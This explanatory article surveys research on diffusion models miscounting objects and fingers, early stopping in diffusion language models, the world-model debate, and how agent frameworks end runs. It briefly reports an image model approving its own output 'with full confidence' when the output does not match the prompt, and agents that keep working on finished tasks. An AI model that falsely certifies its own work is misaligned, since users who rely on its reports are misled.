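Diffusion models revise their whole output at every step, usually on a canvas of fixed size. Diffusion image generators often draw the wrong number of objects or fingers. Language models that use diffusion can cut an answer short because the canvas has too much room for it.

### Where an image gets its number of objects

To train an image generator, developers mix a picture x₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions:

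xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε.

The network receives the mixture of picture and noise, the noise level t and the picture's caption, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the picture. Most large models use a compressed version of the picture. To generate an image, software starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes perhaps 40 small steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

When a prompt asks for five apples, a text encoder, which is a separate network, first turns the prompt into vectors. In the early steps of generation, the image is nearly all noise, so the diffusion network can settle only the coarse layout, such as where the large shapes go. Later steps add edges and texture. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested when the number has its effect by changing the number word in the prompt for only five or six steps at a time. In all three models they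 timed, words for small numbers moved the count in the right direction only during the first few of these periods. By the time the apples are recognizable, it is mostly too late for the word "five" to change how many there are.

### The 2025 test of counts from 1 to 15

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on requests for images of 1 to 15 objects. The objects were of six kinds, including fruit, animals and furniture, in various scenes and styles. Each model produced four images per request. Five graduate students judged the images, and a model passed if at least one of the four had exactly the right number of objects.

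Google's Imagen 3 did best, passing 43 per cent of requests, and Recraft V3 did worst, passing 25 per cent. The models passed about 60 to 80 per cent of requests for 1 to 5 objects, and between 10 and 30 per cent for 6 to 10. For 11 to 15 objects, only three models exceeded 10 per cent. These rates overstate how often a single image is right, because the models had four attempts at each request. If each image has the same independent chance of being right, a pass rate of 10 per cent corresponds to 2.6 per cent per image.

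*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each number of objects, also based on human counts. GPT-4o's image generator was always right for one, two and three objects, but was right only 71 per cent of the time for five and 12.5 per cent for ten.

Guo and colleagues also tried to make the task easier by rewording the prompt. They broke the number into a product ("3 times 4 watermelons") or a sum, asked for a grid, or described where the objects should go. Average accuracy in this part of the study fell from 42 per cent with the original prompts to 34 per cent with grids, 26 with products, 23 with sums and 20 with positions.

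Guo and colleagues suggest that one cause is CLIP, a text encoder in several older models that was trained to match pictures with captions and handles complex instructions poorly. But models with more capable encoders also failed. Some of the reworded prompts were also no simpler than the originals. Because 13 is prime, for example, a request for 13 watermelons became "1 times 13". The model also still has to turn the reworded prompt into a layout, the step that later experiments identified as the weak point.

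### Counts and hands in 2026

These scores are now out of date. Recent models score about 90 per cent on GenEval, an older benchmark that tests colours, positions and counts of up to four. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) therefore introduced 801 much harder prompts. One group tests quantity and precision, with requests for 35 objects, exact ratios or a particular reading on a ruler. The table shows how often images in that group met every requirement.

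| System | Quantity and precision, strict score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 |

OpenAI's image models have improved since GPT-Image-1, but a language model that writes a drawing program does far better than any of the image generators, some of which may not be pure diffusion models. A program can use a loop to repeat a shape exactly 35 times, although Hu and colleagues found the resulting pictures less attractive. They also found that GPT-Image-2.5's score in this group rose from 13.2 to 24.3 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. The group also includes angles and ratios, so some of that gain may not have come from better counting.

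*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for up to 100 objects and gave partial credit, so an image missing a quarter of the objects scores about 0.75. With one kind of object, FLUX.2 dev scored 0.56 on requests for 1 to 25 objects and 0.08 on requests for 76 to 100. The scores of all five commercial systems in the study fell in the same way, but some of their images date from early 2025, and OpenAI's came from the old DALL-E 3.

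The evidence on hands is less precise. *HandEval* (2025) described extra and missing fingers as frequent even in the most advanced image models of the time. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) still uses an automatic check for extra, missing and fused fingers, so researchers evidently still expect such errors, but this doesn't show how often the newest generators make them. Measured error rates also depend on how an error is defined. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats only six or more fingers as a counting error, because a real photograph may hide some of the five.

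Automatic checks can also miscount. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic methods with human counts of objects and of parts such as turbine blades and clover leaflets. On usable pictures of clover, even GPT-5.5 matched the human count only 60 per cent of the time. In the main comparison, every automatic method understated the difference between the two image generators by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. A small change in an automatic score for finger counts may therefore be weak evidence that a model has got better or worse at drawing the right number of fingers.

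### Why a hand can have six fingers

Critics often cite six-fingered hands as evidence that image generators lack a world model, but researchers have proposed more specific causes. One is that late denoising is too local, as *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* proposes. The denoiser that Kamb and Ganguli derive there compares the noisy patch u around each pixel with every patch p in the training images, and averages the pixels at the centres of those patches, cₚ:

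x̂ = Σ Wₚ·cₚ, with Wₚ proportional to exp(−‖u − p‖² / 2σ²).

Here σ is the rescaled noise level. Patches that resemble u get most of the weight, so each part of the image comes to look like some part of a training image.

If a denoiser is trained on one black picture and one white picture, and sets each pixel using only the 3 × 3 square around it, it can produce a great many pictures with both black and white areas. Each pixel only has to match the majority colour of its square, so a picture can meet this condition everywhere and still, as a whole, resemble neither of the originals.

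Kamb and Ganguli found that the neighbourhoods in trained convolutional networks shrink as denoising proceeds, to less than about 5 pixels across in the late steps. At that stage, two distant regions can each develop into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there already are. Starting from the same noise, the theory and the trained networks produced the same trousers with three legs and tops with three arms.

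The theory fits less well when a network has attention. On small photographs, the median r² between predicted and actual images fell from at least 0.90 without attention to about 0.77 with it. The network with attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the patchwork that the theory predicted. Local denoising may therefore still contribute to errors in such models, but it cannot explain everything they generate.

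A second explanation is that diffusion models can generate values that fall in gaps in their training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on single numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It sometimes generated numbers between the clusters, such as 1.5, which the training data did not contain. The ideal denoiser switches abruptly from pulling a number towards 1 to pulling it towards 2, but a neural network learns a more gradual switch, so a number near the boundary may not reach either cluster. These in-between numbers became rarer with more training data and disappeared when the exact mathematical denoiser replaced the network.

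Aithal and colleagues found related errors in generated pictures. They trained a model on images that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5 per cent of the images it generated repeated a shape. In the network's internal representation, images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers.

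The evidence for hands is the weakest part of this argument. Six does not lie between any two numbers of fingers in the training photographs, so the model would have to be blending something else, such as two positions of the same finger, and Aithal and colleagues did not show that it does. Local denoising could also explain the two squares, if the top and bottom of the image each develop a square independently.

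The exact denoisers help separate the two explanations. Kamb and Ganguli's formula involves no learned approximation yet still produces three-legged trousers, so local denoising is enough to cause such errors. In the experiment with single numbers, there are no neighbourhoods, so smoothing must be the cause. Both mechanisms occur in small models and could act together. Nobody has yet shown how much either contributes when a large text-to-image model draws the wrong number of fingers.

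Whatever their cause, these errors can often be detected during generation. At each step, the model's current prediction can be used to estimate the finished image. For faulty images, this estimate keeps changing at a stage when it has already stabilised for correct ones. By discarding images with unstable estimates, Aithal and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the hands with a wrong number of fingers while keeping 81 per cent of the others.

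### Does the number get lost in the text encoder or overruled by the noise?

None of those experiments tested whether a model can produce the number of objects requested in a prompt. For a request such as "twenty apples", the encoder might not pass on the number, or the starting noise might determine the count regardless of what the encoder passes on.

Zhao and colleagues found strong evidence that the starting noise influences how many objects a diffusion model draws. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open model, on artificial pictures with known counts, then combined 100 samples of starting noise with 3,000 prompts. Each noise sample tended to produce a particular number of objects, in nearly the same places, even when the prompts asked for different numbers. More training data did not solve the problem. The three models they fine-tuned, on between 1,000 and 500,000 pictures, produced exactly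 the number requested less than 23 per cent of the time.

Yue and Vance repeated this kind of test on five models without fine-tuning them. They kept the noise the same, changed the number in the prompt and had people count the objects. When the two images contained different numbers of objects, they recorded how often the prompt with the larger number had produced more. If the number in the prompt had no effect on the image, a model would score 50 per cent.

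| Model | Larger request gives more, 2–8 objects (%) | Larger request gives more, 12–25 objects (%) | Exact count, 12–30 objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 57 | 4 |
| SDXL | 89 | 65 | 3 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89 | 73 | 13 |
| Qwen-Image | 99 | 78 | 21 |

All five models respond to small numbers. Above ten, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion no longer respond reliably, while the last two models still follow the number loosely. The figures come from only 16 kinds of object, so the uncertainty is large. For Stable Diffusion, the range for 12 to 25 objects is 43 to 69 per cent.

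Yue and Vance then tested whether the noise determines the count in Stable Diffusion. Above ten objects, changing the number in the prompt left the layout largely intact but changed the count by a factor of roughly 1.7, up or down. Using entirely new noise changed the count by a factor of about 1.6. When they replaced only the fine detail of the noise (anything smaller than an eighth of the image), the layout stayed the same, but the count still changed by a factor of about 1.4. The noise thus determines the layout, as Zhao and colleagues found, but in this model the layout does not determine the count. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues report that training made their model depend more on the noise.

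The text encoder does preserve some information about the number. A linear probe on CLIP's summary of the prompt put pairs of numbers in the right order 89 per cent of the time when the pair included a large number it had not seen before. This shows only that the number's rough size is decodable, so Yue and Vance also tried to make the model use it. They amplified the number's effect in the first ten steps, gave the number to only one of the model's encoders at a time, and fine-tuned the model on pictures it had generated, with the objects counted. None of these changes made the model follow large numbers reliably.

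The model can draw large numbers of objects. After fine-tuning on pictures with deliberately scrambled numbers, it drew 33 to 36 objects whether the prompt asked for 12 or 25. But it lacks a connection between a particular large number and that many places in the image.

### Giving the model a layout

If that connection is the problem, giving the model the objects' places directly should help. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the model's own pictures, arranged copies of it in a grid and added so much noise that the grid was barely present. The model then finished the picture, running the last 31 of its 40 steps. People counted the requested number of objects in 59 per cent of these images, compared with 4 per cent of images made from the prompt alone. When the grid's rows and columns were instead described in words, an automatic count found the exact number in at most 7 per cent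 of images.

The researchers also tested prompts that conflicted with the grid. When the prompt named a different number, three models kept the number in the grid in 50 to 64 per cent of images and drew the number in the prompt in at most 3.5 per cent. When the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion usually kept the grid but filled it with the new object. The first test favoured the grid because generation started after most of the steps in which number words have an effect. But even when Yue and Vance started generation earlier, words for large numbers had hardly any influence.

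Zhao and colleagues built the layout into the noise by marking out one box per object and reducing the noise inside the boxes to a tenth of its strength. They then trained the model with this noise. On their artificial pictures, accuracy at producing the exact number of objects rose from 20.0 to 85.3 per cent, and from 3.8 to 75 per cent for more than 30 objects. A program outside the network does the counting, as with the countdowns that help language models write to a set length.

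Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why the arrangement matters. Suppose an image has room for M separate objects and the generator places n objects at random. Two objects in the same place merge into one, so the expected number of visible objects is

M·(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ).

If objects are placed at random in 100 positions, and those that land in the same position merge into one, a request for 10 objects gives 9.6 on average, but a request for 50 gives only 39.5. A grid avoids these collisions. In tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, prompts that asked for a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for natural scenes and 0.32 for random arrangements. They did not compare grids with matching prompts that left the layout open, so their result does not contradict the 2025 finding that grid prompts lowered accuracy. Collisions cannot explain images with too many objects.

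Other methods let the model begin a layout and then correct it. CountGen, by Lital Binyamin and colleagues, uses the model's internal features to separate and count the objects while they are still forming. If the number is wrong, it produces a corrected layout and guides the remaining steps towards it. In tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, CountGen scored 0.69 for up to 25 objects of one kind, compared with 0.55 for SDXL, but its score fell to 0.13 for more than 75.

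A lighter intervention changes the attention that links the image to the prompt. *CountSteer* (Boo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal signals differ depending on whether the image has the right number of objects. Steering attention with these signals improved accuracy by about 4 per cent, which suggests that they have some influence on the count, but much less than a layout does.

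A model can also inspect the finished picture and start again if the number is wrong. According to *Banana100* (2026), summaries of Nano Banana Pro's reasoning include such a check, but it rarely leads to a second attempt. The model tends to approve the image with full confidence even when it does not match the prompt at all.

### Why more room can make a text shorter

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and replaces some of them with tokens at each step. Most such models need the number of positions in advance. If the answer is shorter than the row, end tokens fill the rest.

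This padding gives the end token two meanings. On a canvas of 1,024 tokens, a 100-token training answer is followed by 924 end tokens. The first marks the end of the answer, and the other 923 only fill space. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) explains how this can make the model stop too early. The model learns that positions near the end of the canvas almost always contain an end token. Since these models commonly fill in their highest-confidence tokens first, end tokens can appear there before the answer is written. Each one makes another end token more likely in the position before it, so they spread back towards the prompt. In one example with 1,024 positions, the model wrote "Sure" and filled the rest with end tokens.

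The probability that the model stops depends on both the text and the amount of empty space after it, and a larger canvas can produce a shorter answer. Making the model less confident about end tokens can cause the opposite error, where it keeps writing and solves the same problem several times.

Two methods change the padding instead. *Rainbow Padding* fills the unused positions with a repeating cycle of different tokens, so that no single token dominates the end of the canvas. *VoidPadding* (2026) adds a separate token for empty space and uses the end token only to mark the end of the answer.

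*Diffusion LLM with Native Variable Generation Lengths* (2025) describes a model that writes one block of text after another until it produces an end token, so its output length does not have to be chosen in advance. Training masks each ordinary token with probability t but masks every end token, so the model always has to predict from the text where an answer ends. The training sequences also join several unrelated conversations, so padding does not always follow an end token.

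A fixed canvas wastes computation even when it doesn't shorten the answer. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the original software for Dream, one of these models, keeps filling in positions after an end token, although they cannot affect the answer. This can distort speed comparisons. On a set of programming tasks, one decoding method took 6.9 minutes and another took 19.3, mainly because the first filled in the trailing end tokens in bulk. Most of the difference disappeared once the software did this automatically for both.

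*Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (2026) proposes trimming the canvas before generation. The model reads the prompt and assigns each empty position a probability of containing an end token. The software uses these probabilities to estimate the answer's length, then removes the surplus positions. The method assumes that the model represents the required length after reading only the prompt, much as probes can partly predict the length of an ordinary model's reply. But if the model learned from canvases padded with end tokens, the probabilities also reflect how close each position is to the end of the canvas, so the estimate could be too short.

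## Do these failures show that a world model is missing?

A hand with six fingers, a list of six items where the user asked for five, and an agent that keeps working on a finished task all break a constraint on the whole output. Critics often conclude from such failures that the systems have no internal model of hands, lists or tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system with a model of hands, lists or tasks would respect their global constraints.
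2. Current systems violate those constraints.
3. So they have no such model.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this argument in full in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025). He defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. A conventional chess program has one, because it records which piece stands on which square and updates the record after every move. Marcus argues that language models play openings well because their training data contains many, but that by the middle of the game they often lose track of the position and start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet it made such a move in a game a reader sent him. His other examples include a picture of a puppy with five legs and a variant of tic-tac-toe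 in which Grok 3 played on after Marcus had won.

These examples make a stronger case than the three lines above. The lack of a board representation would explain both why a model plays worse in unfamiliar positions and why it breaks a rule it can state. Marcus accepts that world models leave out details, but he expects them to be stable, especially in a game whose rules are fixed.

Newer systems make fewer of these errors. Later in 2025, in *Spinal Tap meets John Malkovich*, Marcus mocked a generated picture of a man on a unicycle without pedals. Someone replied with a picture from a newer OpenAI model. Marcus called the new picture "infinitely better", but then noticed that the rider's bass guitar had five strings at one end and four at the other. Each end looks right by itself, so the picture breaks only a global constraint.

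### A state that drives the output

The argument depends on what counts as a world model, and researchers have proposed several tests. One is to look for an internal state that a probe can read and that determines what the network does. The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and never saw the board or the rules. Its most likely next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. When the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02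 per cent, so the network had not simply memorized games.

A small neural network used as a probe could read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent on an untrained transformer. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, and compared the predicted moves with those that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors instead of 2.59), even though the network cannot have learned the legal moves for those boards from any game.

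*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe is enough to read the board if it labels discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The probe read up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, and adding a single direction to the activations flipped a disc as effectively as the more complicated method.

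Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn results of this kind into a definition. Let W be the state of the world, φ(W) a simplified description of it, such as the position on the board, and z the network's activations. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, for example a linear probe, satisfies

g(z) = φ(W).

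To exclude trivial cases, the definition counts a model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same description from the network's input. It also distinguishes models that have a causal effect on the output. It does not require the network to represent how actions change the world, and it does not treat perfect accuracy as proof of a model. For example, a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a table of move sequences, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

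The condition about the input matters for counting because some counts are plain sums over the input tokens. The number of times "apple" occurs in a list is one example. A linear function can compute it without any network, so a linear probe that finds it in the activations is no evidence of a learned model. The number of characters since the last line break is not a plain sum, because which tokens to add depends on where the break was. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count therefore meets the condition, and changing it moves the newline. Marcus wrote that Othello was the only solid result of this kind he had seen. The Haiku study, which appeared later in 2025, adds another, though its "world" is a single line of text.

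Even the Othello network seems to combine its representation of the board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often works out the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves at this stage, which suggests that the network continues to use the board as well.

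The board representation also supports some tasks better than others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game. After training on all the random games, the models made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time when producing a single move, but their error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two in a row.

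### The same state from different histories

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for a world model using only the network's outputs. They consider domains with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them (deterministic finite automata). The network should allow the same continuations after two histories if they lead to the same state, and different continuations if they lead to different states.

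According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a task, some continuation is valid after only one of them. That continuation may be long, so checking only the next token can miss serious gaps in a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no count, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of states.

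Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest in simulated traffic, and others from random walks. The table shows the results.

| Training routes | Legal next turns (%) | Intersection read by a probe (%) | Same continuations from the same state (%) | Distinguishing continuations found (%) | Valid routes with 10% detours (%) |
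|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Shortest in simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. But when the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with another legal turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced one in ten, it fell to 8 per cent. Checking that the model's next turns were legal and that a probe was accurate had not revealed this weakness.

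Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the transformer trained on random walks. They used the real streets and added a new one only when a route could not otherwise continue. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the transformer's map.

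That map came from the transformer that coped best with detours. Even when random turns replaced half of its choices, 97 per cent of its routes were valid. It scored 50 per cent for treating equal states alike, but the test is strict. Two histories that lead to the same state fail if a single turn in any of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one history and not after the other. If each continuation had 50 turns and each turn had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing such a mismatch, only 47 per cent of pairs would pass. This transformer therefore seems to have a flawed map, while the one trained on shortest routes has something closer to a collection of routes.

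The training data had a similar effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the network trained on random games and another that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. When different games led to the same board, the random-game network treated them alike 98 per cent of the time, while the championship network essentially never did. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, 97 per cent of the random-game network's games remained valid, compared with 5 per cent of the championship network's. Expert games visit a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict them well without representing the board correctly in all positions.

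### Constraints in cases the network has not seen

A stricter test is whether a network can apply a constraint to cases missing from its training data. Suppose that turning right always undoes turning left. If turning left takes a robot from position 2 to position 1, then turning right must take it from 1 to 2. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states around such constraints. For one action, they withheld 10 per cent of the transitions from training, choosing only those that could be deduced from the constraint and the remaining transitions.

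Networks trained in the usual way, with every intermediate state visible, learned all the transitions they had seen but got under 1 per cent of the withheld ones right. Detkov and Thomson then trained the same networks on the same paths but hid the intermediate states from the input, so the networks had to work out the combined effect of two actions. Average accuracy rose to 96 per cent on three kinds of constraint: one action undoes another, the order of two actions makes no difference, and one action has the same effect as two others in sequence.

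They explain the difference with a linear model in which each state s is a vector xₛ and each action a matrix. When the state after "left" is hidden, the product of the matrix M_L and xₛ has to serve as the starting point for the next action, which encourages the network to represent it in the same form as any other state. Going left and then right returns to the start on every path seen in training, which gives

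M_R·M_L = I,

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. This equation applies to the withheld transitions too. When all the states are visible, training never requires it, because the network can learn each step separately.

The effect also appeared in more realistic settings. In models of scanned homes, accuracy on withheld movements was 66 per cent with hidden states and 13 per cent without. On family relations such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored 81 per cent with hidden states and 0 per cent without. But the language models had a shortcut, because their training text could include "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" before a question about Dana's grandparent. In an artificial version of the task, removing such shortcuts lowered accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent.

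Neither kind of training taught networks that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start. Of all these constraints, this one is the closest to counting. Accuracy also fell when one inference depended on another, from 95 per cent for transitions that followed directly from what the network had seen to 49 per cent for those that required one further inference and 15 per cent for those that required two. Training on longer paths improved these figures. The study is good evidence that a network can have a perfect record of individual steps without learning the rule that connects them. It also shows that the training objective can cause this failure, since the architecture and the data stayed the same.

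*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a transformer that accurately predicted planetary orbits, even in solar systems it had not seen. After further training on a small set of gravitational forces, the forces it predicted for other cases followed a nonsensical law, which changed with the sample of data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravity did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also adapted Othello networks to new tasks, and the networks tended to generalize based on which next moves were legal instead of the full board.

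### The seven states of "exactly five items"

Keeping track of a list can be defined precisely by comparing histories. Two histories are in the same state if the same continuations complete both correctly. Suppose a model has to write exactly five items and then the end token. Before the end token there are seven states: zero, one, two, three, four or five items, and too many. Three items and four items are different states because "one more item, then end" completes the list only after four. Six items and nine items are the same state because no continuation can make either list valid. "Pear, fig, plum" and "kiwi, lime, date" are also the same state, since only the number of items matters. If the user also forbids repeats, those two lists become different states because "fig" can be added only to the second.

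When a list has zero to four items, the only valid next token is another item. A model that always writes another item therefore makes five correct choices out of six but never produces a valid list. A network that groups states by their legal next moves, as the Othello networks tended to, would merge these five states into one.

The table gives the stop probabilities of three imaginary models after four, five and six items. All three have a stop probability of zero before the fourth item.

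| Model | After 4 items (%) | After 5 items (%) | After 6 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged states | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Weak stop signal | 0 | 40 | 90 |

With random sampling, the model with merged states stops after four items 40 per cent of the time, after five 24 per cent of the time, and later the rest of the time. If someone else writes lists of four and five items and the model continues both in the same way, its behaviour does not distinguish the two lengths.

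The model with the wrong limit always writes six items. It must distinguish every count to do this reliably, so only its comparison with the limit is wrong. It would still be scored as failing to distinguish four from five on the metrics that Vafa and colleagues used in 2024, because those metrics compare a model's continuations with the correct ones. Finding the intact count requires comparing the model's continuations with each other.

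The model with the weak stop signal also writes six items under greedy decoding if it assigns the remaining 60 per cent probability to another item. With random sampling, it stops correctly 40 per cent of the time. So two models can produce the same six-item list for different reasons, even though both have counted correctly.

Another kind of error is treating the same state as different states. If a model stops after five items separated by commas but after four on separate lines, its count depends on the list's formatting. Claude Sonnet 5 makes this kind of error, since its counting limit depends on the separator between items.

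These comparisons cover only the model's output. A network could also represent four and five differently but not use the difference to determine whether to stop. To detect this, researchers would need a probe that controls for position, or another question whose answer depends on the count, such as how many items are still missing.

### Do the premises hold?

According to the first premise, a system with a model would respect its constraints. This is true only if the model covers the case, is accurate enough and influences the output, and if the software's choice of tokens doesn't undo that influence. A violation shows that at least one of these conditions failed, but not which one.

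A model may have a correct internal state that doesn't influence its output, as studies of short lists suggest for some counts. Marcus himself mentions this possibility in a note, citing work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that language models can encode simple facts faithfully without decoding them faithfully. He suspects the encoding also becomes unreliable as the facts get more complex.

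A world model may also be accurate only within a certain range. Claude Fable 5's abrupt failure at a little over 300 identical symbols is little evidence about how it handles lists of five. Performance that changes with irrelevant details, such as the separator between items or a detour on a familiar route, is better evidence for Marcus's view than a fixed upper limit, because it is harder to reconcile with his demand for stability.

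People also miscount and lose track of long tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) argues that humans have world models only in a loose sense, as messy patterns of thought that approximate the ideal when they work well. Its author, Scott Alexander, asked a five-year-old questions that Marcus had used against GPT. If we accept that people have world models despite their errors, an error alone can't show that a machine lacks one. But this argument covers only the kinds of errors that people also make. A tired chess player may overlook a threat, but as Marcus points out, no experienced player would move a queen through a knight.

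The second premise, that current systems violate global constraints, is true but leaves out how often and under what conditions. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted that models keep improving, though he considered this a limited point. Fewer errors do not settle whether a system has a world model either, since the random Connect Four program and the transformer trained on shortest routes both did well on ordinary tests. Researchers therefore need tests in which a shortcut and a real world model would give different results. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses probes to look for the state inside the network and also checks whether the network assigns suitable probabilities to valid and invalid actions.

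Marcus's side has a good reply to the point about unused states. If a network represents the right count but writes six items anyway, the count doesn't help the user, and it arguably isn't a model in the sense that matters, which requires the network to use it. The Othello studies support this standard, since they argue for a world model by showing that the network's representation of the board affects its moves.

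However, anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that the network has no representation of the count, and this matters for repairs. If the count is present, changing the last steps of the computation may fix the failure, whereas a network without a count has to learn one or get it from outside. A network may also use a state for one output and ignore it for another. For example, it could number its items correctly from 1 to 6 when it should have stopped after the fifth. It would then have a working model for numbering but not for stopping, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it has a world model would leave out that difference.

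### Which conclusion each failure supports

Concluding that a system has no relevant state requires the strongest evidence. The system's behaviour should not depend on the true state even in easy cases, and probes that exclude simpler cues should find no sign of that state. Sometimes the design alone can show this. For example, the late steps of the convolutional image generators that draw three-legged trousers are too local to register how many legs the whole picture has.

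If a model performs reliably up to a limit and then fails, that is evidence that it has a bounded state. Most language models that researchers have tested count identical symbols this way. If success instead depends on how the model reached a state, the state is fragmented. This was the case for the Othello network trained on championship games and the transformer trained on shortest taxi routes. Both did well on familiar sequences of moves or turns but could not handle sequences unlike those in their training data.

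A failure is due to an unused state if the network represents the correct value, changing that value does not change the faulty output, and some other output shows that the value is available. The counting studies have established some of these conditions for several models, but not all three for any one model.

Marcus's chess examples fit more than one of these diagnoses. A model that plays a legal opening and then makes illegal moves could have a board representation that works only in familiar positions, or it could have memorized openings and have no board representation at all. Starting games with random legal moves would help test this, because memorized openings would be useless. If the model still made legal moves for some time, it would have to be tracking the position in some form.

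An image generator that draws a six-fingered hand may have no representation of the number of fingers, or it may have one that fails in unusual poses or does not affect the late steps of generation. One picture is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would have to vary the pose and the starting noise, look for the number of fingers in the activations at each step, and change that represented number to see whether the hand changes too.

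## How do AI agents decide that a task is finished?

Most tasks that people give to AI agents have no number that marks when they are finished, unlike writing a list of five items. An agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop. In each round, the model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and starts the next round.

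Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under $400. The agent should stop searching once it has enough information to choose a flight, and end the run once the airline confirms the booking. It should also end the run if no flight costs less than $400, if it needs a passport number that only the user has, or if it has spent the time or money allowed for the task. A program can check only the last of these conditions by counting. The others depend on the state of the world, which the agent has to infer from web pages and error messages.

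### Where the stop signal comes from

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that includes the loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used frameworks determine whether to run another round. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model writes.

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
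| A reply without a tool call | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| A call to a special "finish" tool | 3 | smolagents, AutoGPT |
| A fixed phrase in the model's text | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A signal from the model, type not documented | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A rule or counter in the program | 3 | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Not documented | 1 | CrewAI |

Many frameworks also cap the number of rounds as a precaution. The default cap is 20 in Vercel's AI SDK and 500 in OpenHands, a program for coding agents.

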